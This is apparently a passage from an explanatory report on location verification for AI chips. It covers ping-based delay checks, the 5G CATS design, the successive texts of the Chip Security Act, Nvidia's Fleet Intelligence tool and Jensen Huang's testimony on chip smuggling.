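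The prototypes show that an H100 can sign a reply and a server can time it, but not how often a worldwide system would wrongly suspect honest owners. Older chips may also pose problems. Nvidia's own location tool supports signed identity checks only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, both newer than the H100, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

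Two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations told Reuters that the company already tracks its own AI chips, and others in its data centres, for security reasons. Google did not comment, and Reuters did not report how the tracking works. If the account is right, tracking a very large number of chips is practical for a company that controls the buildings and the network. Tracking chips whose owner may want to hide them is much harder.

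Voltgrid News, citing a press account of CSET's work, puts the precision at about 20 miles at best, while the CAIS Action Fund puts it at about 50 miles. In research on locating internet servers, Kohls and Diaz (2022) achieved a median error below 100 km in Europe with 80 landmarks, according to the design note, though up to half of the errors could be much larger. Any of these levels of precision is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not two data centres in the same city.

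Honest replies vary in how long they take, which limits the precision of a location check. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) simulated how much difference the network makes. Each millisecond of variation that a server has to tolerate adds about 100 km of uncertainty. Over an ordinary 5G mobile connection, the gap between the fastest honest reply and the acceptance limit was 39.28 ms, or more than 3,900 km. A low-delay form of 5G cut the gap to 2.60 ms, or about 260 km. The design would put a 5G radio in the same package as the GPU and a private mobile cell at each site, so it could not help with chips already in use. The team simulated only one device per cell and has not tested the system on real chips.

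Researchers also disagree about how long deployment would take. IAPS thought it might take as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald say about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rated the method highly feasible but allowed two to four years. The chip industry's trade association has called the proposed tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). That claim is hard to maintain for the basic method now that Nvidia offers a tool based on network delays, but it is more plausible for reliable worldwide enforcement.

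### Is it a backdoor, a kill switch or spyware?

A basic ping check is not a backdoor, because the signature gives the landmark no access to the machine's files or controls.

The basic version is also not a kill switch, because the chip keeps working after a failed check. The system in *5G CATS* does have a kill switch, although the paper describes the system as a way of certifying location. Each successful check gives the chip a short "execution lease", and the chip stops computing when the lease runs out. Cutting the radio link would also stop it.

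Whether the check counts as spyware is harder to settle. An owner who has read the terms and opened the firewall clearly knows about the check, but consent means less if the law makes the check a condition of buying the chip. A second-hand buyer may not know about it. Clear notice to every new owner and software that owners can inspect would each remove much of this problem.

### The dispute over new vulnerabilities

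A location check could make a chip less secure even if it is not a backdoor, a kill switch or spyware. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warned that attackers might exploit the new function to find chips in military, government and other sensitive systems. Worse, it said, the function could become an entry point for an attack that disables the chips. Older chips might keep such flaws for years after they were fixed in newer models.

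The CAIS Action Fund replies that the check can use the secure channels through which chips already prove their identity, and can run separately from the customer's computing. How much damage a flaw could do depends on what the location software can access. An attacker could do little with a small program that can only request a signature and pass it on. If the program could also change the chip's firmware or power settings, the Center's fear of disabled chips would be realistic.

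On privacy, the CAIS Action Fund says that companies would hold the location data and tell the government only when they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. It also says that operators already monitor each GPU's temperature and power use, which can reveal more about the owner's work than location does. But thieves could still steal the data from the companies. CSET wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, and an independent, BIS-certified operator to run the servers. That would make it harder for smugglers to exploit gaps between companies, and would avoid relying on chipmakers that profit from every sale. It would also create a single list of where the world's most powerful chips are, an attractive target for the same reason that Clipper's key database was. If chips proved only that they were in a permitted area, the list would contain less detail,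 and sensitive sites could use inspections instead.

The Center also objects that location checks would need extra components and power and would slow the chips down. This objection applies much more to designs like *5G CATS* than to software that occasionally signs a message.

The Center's remaining objection, that a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, holds however well engineers design the check. The Center points out that a chip in Singapore might belong to Google's or Microsoft's regional cloud, or a Chinese shell company might be using it to train a model. The ping would return the same result in both cases, so regulators would also have to find out who owns the server and who is renting it.

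## The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own location tool

The *Chip Security Act* (2025) would make some form of location check a condition of exporting advanced AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House on 15 May 2025 with Foster, Moolenaar and five other members from both parties. The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method, and its drafters have repeatedly changed the instructions the department would have to follow.

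### How the text changed

As introduced, the Chip Security Act gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require that covered chips be "outfitted with" location verification mechanisms before export. It defined a chip security mechanism as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism, and gave no examples.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a complete replacement text dated 15 July 2025, listed four kinds:

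- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic certifications by an American company, or its subsidiary, that it still controls its chips and can account for all of them;
- ping-based location verification through a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can establish a chip's location "with significant confidence".

The draft also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which allowed methods that add nothing to the chip, such as an inspector's visit. An American cloud company could comply abroad by certifying its own inventory, while a foreign one would need an inspection, a ping or something else that Commerce accepted.

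The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another version of the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*). The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment, which gave the bill new urgency (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the main provisions of the approved text and compares them with the original.

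| | May 2025 bill | July 2025 draft | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a mechanism must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern" |
| What exporters or others must report | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | The same | Any failure to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including evidence of tampering |
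| Deadline for the reporting duty | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Deadline for studying stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| What follows if Commerce finds them appropriate | It must require them within two more years | The same | It may require them within two more years |

The reporting duty changed more than the deadlines did. Under the first two texts, an exporter had to report only if it learned that something was wrong, so a smuggled chip that never answered a ping might not have led to a report. The committee's text requires a report when a chip doesn't answer, once the people responsible have had reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This suits a method used mainly to separate chips that answer from those that don't, but it would also produce many reports about chips that are broken or disconnected rather than smuggled.

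The committee's reporting rule no longer mentions unauthorized users. If a Chinese company rented chips in Malaysia, the rule would not obviously require a report, because the chips would still be in Malaysia.

Rehman objects to the longer deadlines because, if Commerce took all the time available, improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the Act became law. The first deadline is easier to defend. Even the most optimistic estimate for deploying a ping system was six months, so 180 days would have left almost no time to write the rules. Rehman also wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, because "periodic" inspections could follow a schedule that smugglers can prepare for, perhaps by setting up dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case.

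Huizenga softened the bill again in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated 28 June. Commerce would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, then propose rules within 270 days and complete them within a year. The rules would have to follow the study's recommendations. They "may include" a reporting duty, which the committee's text had made compulsory. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. It could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness, harmed national security and failed to solve competition from foreign chips, provided it gave Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

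Every version of the Chip Security Act allows, but does not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Any location check depends on this record.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require ten more full-time staff at BIS, at a cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people would be a small team if they also had to follow up on every chip that did not respond to a location check. The estimate does not include Nvidia's costs. The budget office does not count conditions on an export licence as mandates on business, so it left the security mechanisms out of its calculation of what the bill's mandates would cost.

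### Whether the bill contained a kill switch

When Reber published his post on 5 August 2025, the bill did not require a kill switch, but it could have led to one. The study of stronger mechanisms had to cover "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, a phrase broad enough to include slowing them down or switching them off. If Commerce had judged such a method appropriate, it would have had to require it on exported chips within two years of finishing the study, without another vote in Congress.

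Foster had wanted to go further. Before the bill appeared, he told Reuters that he planned to direct regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for stopping them from booting if they were not properly licensed under export controls. The bill that he and Huizenga introduced includes only the tracking proposal.

The July draft closed most of this route. It deleted the study of methods to modify functionality. It also added the earliest known version of a clause under which nothing in the Act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing makes a device work only within a set area. Another line made clear that the Act does not mandate a hardware-based location mechanism. The bill's drafters had thus made a similar distinction three weeks before Reber contrasted user-controlled software with hardwired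 controls.

The July draft did not change the bill, however. The official text on 5 August was still the one from May, and the draft seems to have gone online only on 28 August. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), a discussion draft from the next day for attaching the measure to the annual defence bill, repeated the clause. There is no public evidence of whether Nvidia had seen the July draft when Reber wrote. If he had the Chip Security Act in mind, his post was a fair warning about what Commerce might later have required under the May text, but a poor description of what the bill itself required. A rule that Commerce made after a public study would also not have been the control hidden from users that his opening paragraphs describe.

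The clause doesn't prohibit kill switches. Under the wording of July and August 2025, which Huizenga kept in June 2026, the Act doesn't oblige Commerce to require a kill switch, but the clause doesn't stop Commerce from requiring one. This is weaker than some summaries suggest. CSIS described a draft of the bill as prohibiting features that could disable a chip "without due process". The June version also leaves the department's other export-control powers intact, and the study of improvements can still examine "any other method" of preventing unauthorised use.

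Foster still wants a stricter law. In November 2026 he told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce one in the new year, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which someone would have to verify before a chip could connect. That is much closer to a kill switch than anything in the Chip Security Act. It gives Nvidia a reason to worry that a location mandate would be a first step towards licensing, although Foster's bill would still need a majority to pass.

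### The industry's public and private positions

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster said in the interview, which MIT Technology Review published on 12 November, that Nvidia representatives had privately told him they could implement the bill's requirements. "They never put anything in writing," he said, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). He recalled that when technical safeguards came up, the reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

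Foster, a sponsor of the bill, has an interest in this version of events, and nobody else has confirmed the conversations. Still, the substance of his account has independent support. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as calling software-based location verification "technically feasible to develop", and the company has since developed it.

The association could still be right to doubt that the technology can support worldwide enforcement by a legal deadline. Trade associations asked for it to be "validated at a global deployment scale" before the Act took effect. The Action Fund called this a Catch-22, because the same associations opposed the deployment that would provide the validation. Nvidia has now begun a large deployment itself.

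### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025 as an optional service for companies that run large numbers of its GPUs. An operator installs a small program, called an agent, on its servers. The agent collects measurements such as power use, temperature, workload and errors, along with the software configuration. It sends this data to a service that Nvidia hosts, where the operator can see its machines on one dashboard and group them by site. Nvidia described the agent as read-only, meaning that it can report on a GPU but cannot change the GPU's settings.

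The service uses network delays to estimate a chip's location, precisely enough to indicate the country. Only Nvidia's newer chips support the signed identity checks, so the company has weaker evidence of which chip replied when it is an older model such as the H100.

Nvidia at first presented its location tool as a way to keep data centres running well. It confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country chips were in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, Newsroom America reports.

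Reber had defended "optional software features, controlled by the user" in his post, and the December 2025 version largely met that description. Customers chose whether to install it and could see the results. But the data went to an Nvidia service, so customers who used the dashboard also had to trust Nvidia with the measurements. The general release in May 2026 made the software more widely available, but using it remained optional.

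Nvidia changed the terms on 30 November 2026, when it announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI computing power) outside the United States to adopt the software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits, which BIS is to carry out.

Fleet Intelligence is now effectively mandatory for these customers, because they can refuse it only by giving up Nvidia's chips, and few have a good alternative. Operators still run the agent on their own servers, but they can't freely switch it off or keep the results from an auditor. The tool now meets only one part of Reber's standard, that the control is software.

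The agent still meets his stricter tests. It is read-only, so it cannot shut a chip down and is not a kill switch. The operator knowingly installs it, so it is not a backdoor, nor is it spyware from the operator's point of view. But the companies that rent the chips may not know that measurements of their workloads reach Nvidia, or could reach the US government, even though their supplier has agreed to the monitoring.

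The requirement should make some smuggling harder. Nvidia knows how many chips it has sold to a neocloud, so if thousands of them never appear in the service, it can ask where they are. A shell company posing as a neocloud would have to show that it has working chips in the right country. But the announced rule does not cover distributors that aren't neoclouds, so they can still relabel a shipment and disappear. The tool also makes Nvidia responsible for detecting diversion by its own customers. CSET's researchers had proposed an independent operator for the servers to avoid this conflict of interest.

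### What Huang has said about smuggling

In May 2025 Huang told reporters there was "no evidence" that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's AI chips to China. The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track* contrasted the remark with the newly proposed Chip Security Act, which would have required companies to check for such smuggling.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged before the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China, Faisal reports. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and called for industry and government to work together. He also said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", a purpose the company had declined to discuss a year earlier.

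He did not accept that Nvidia had knowingly taken part, and wrote that he believed the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. This claim covers only what Nvidia believed, and a company that does not look hard for diversion will rarely believe it is happening. Huang said he had not thought that Megaspeed, a company at the centre of recent press reports about possible diversion, was sending chips to China, and that Nvidia was still investigating.

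He also announced that Nvidia has created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board has set up a committee on national security and export controls. The chief security officer, the position Reber held when he wrote in 2025, will report directly to Huang.

### The bill's path through Congress

A contested measure has a better chance of passing if it is attached to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. The August 2025 attempt to attach the Chip Security Act to the NDAA failed, and it was still a separate bill when the Foreign Affairs Committee voted in March 2026.

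*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that a package of changes to the Senate's NDAA would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centres, which a location check cannot detect. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

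By late August all three bills were in the Senate's version. Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, then wrote to House leaders urging them to keep the bills (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Support on the left was just as firm. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

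Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed. He first signalled his support on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the three bills and that negotiators might release the final defence package within days.

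The Act was not yet law on 5 December, and a provision can still be dropped at this stage. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's package. The Chip Security Act's effect will also depend on its final wording. According to Faisal, Commerce would have to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If Commerce can accept inventory monitoring alone, many exporters could comply without location tracking, and Nvidia could argue that Fleet Intelligence already does what the law requires.
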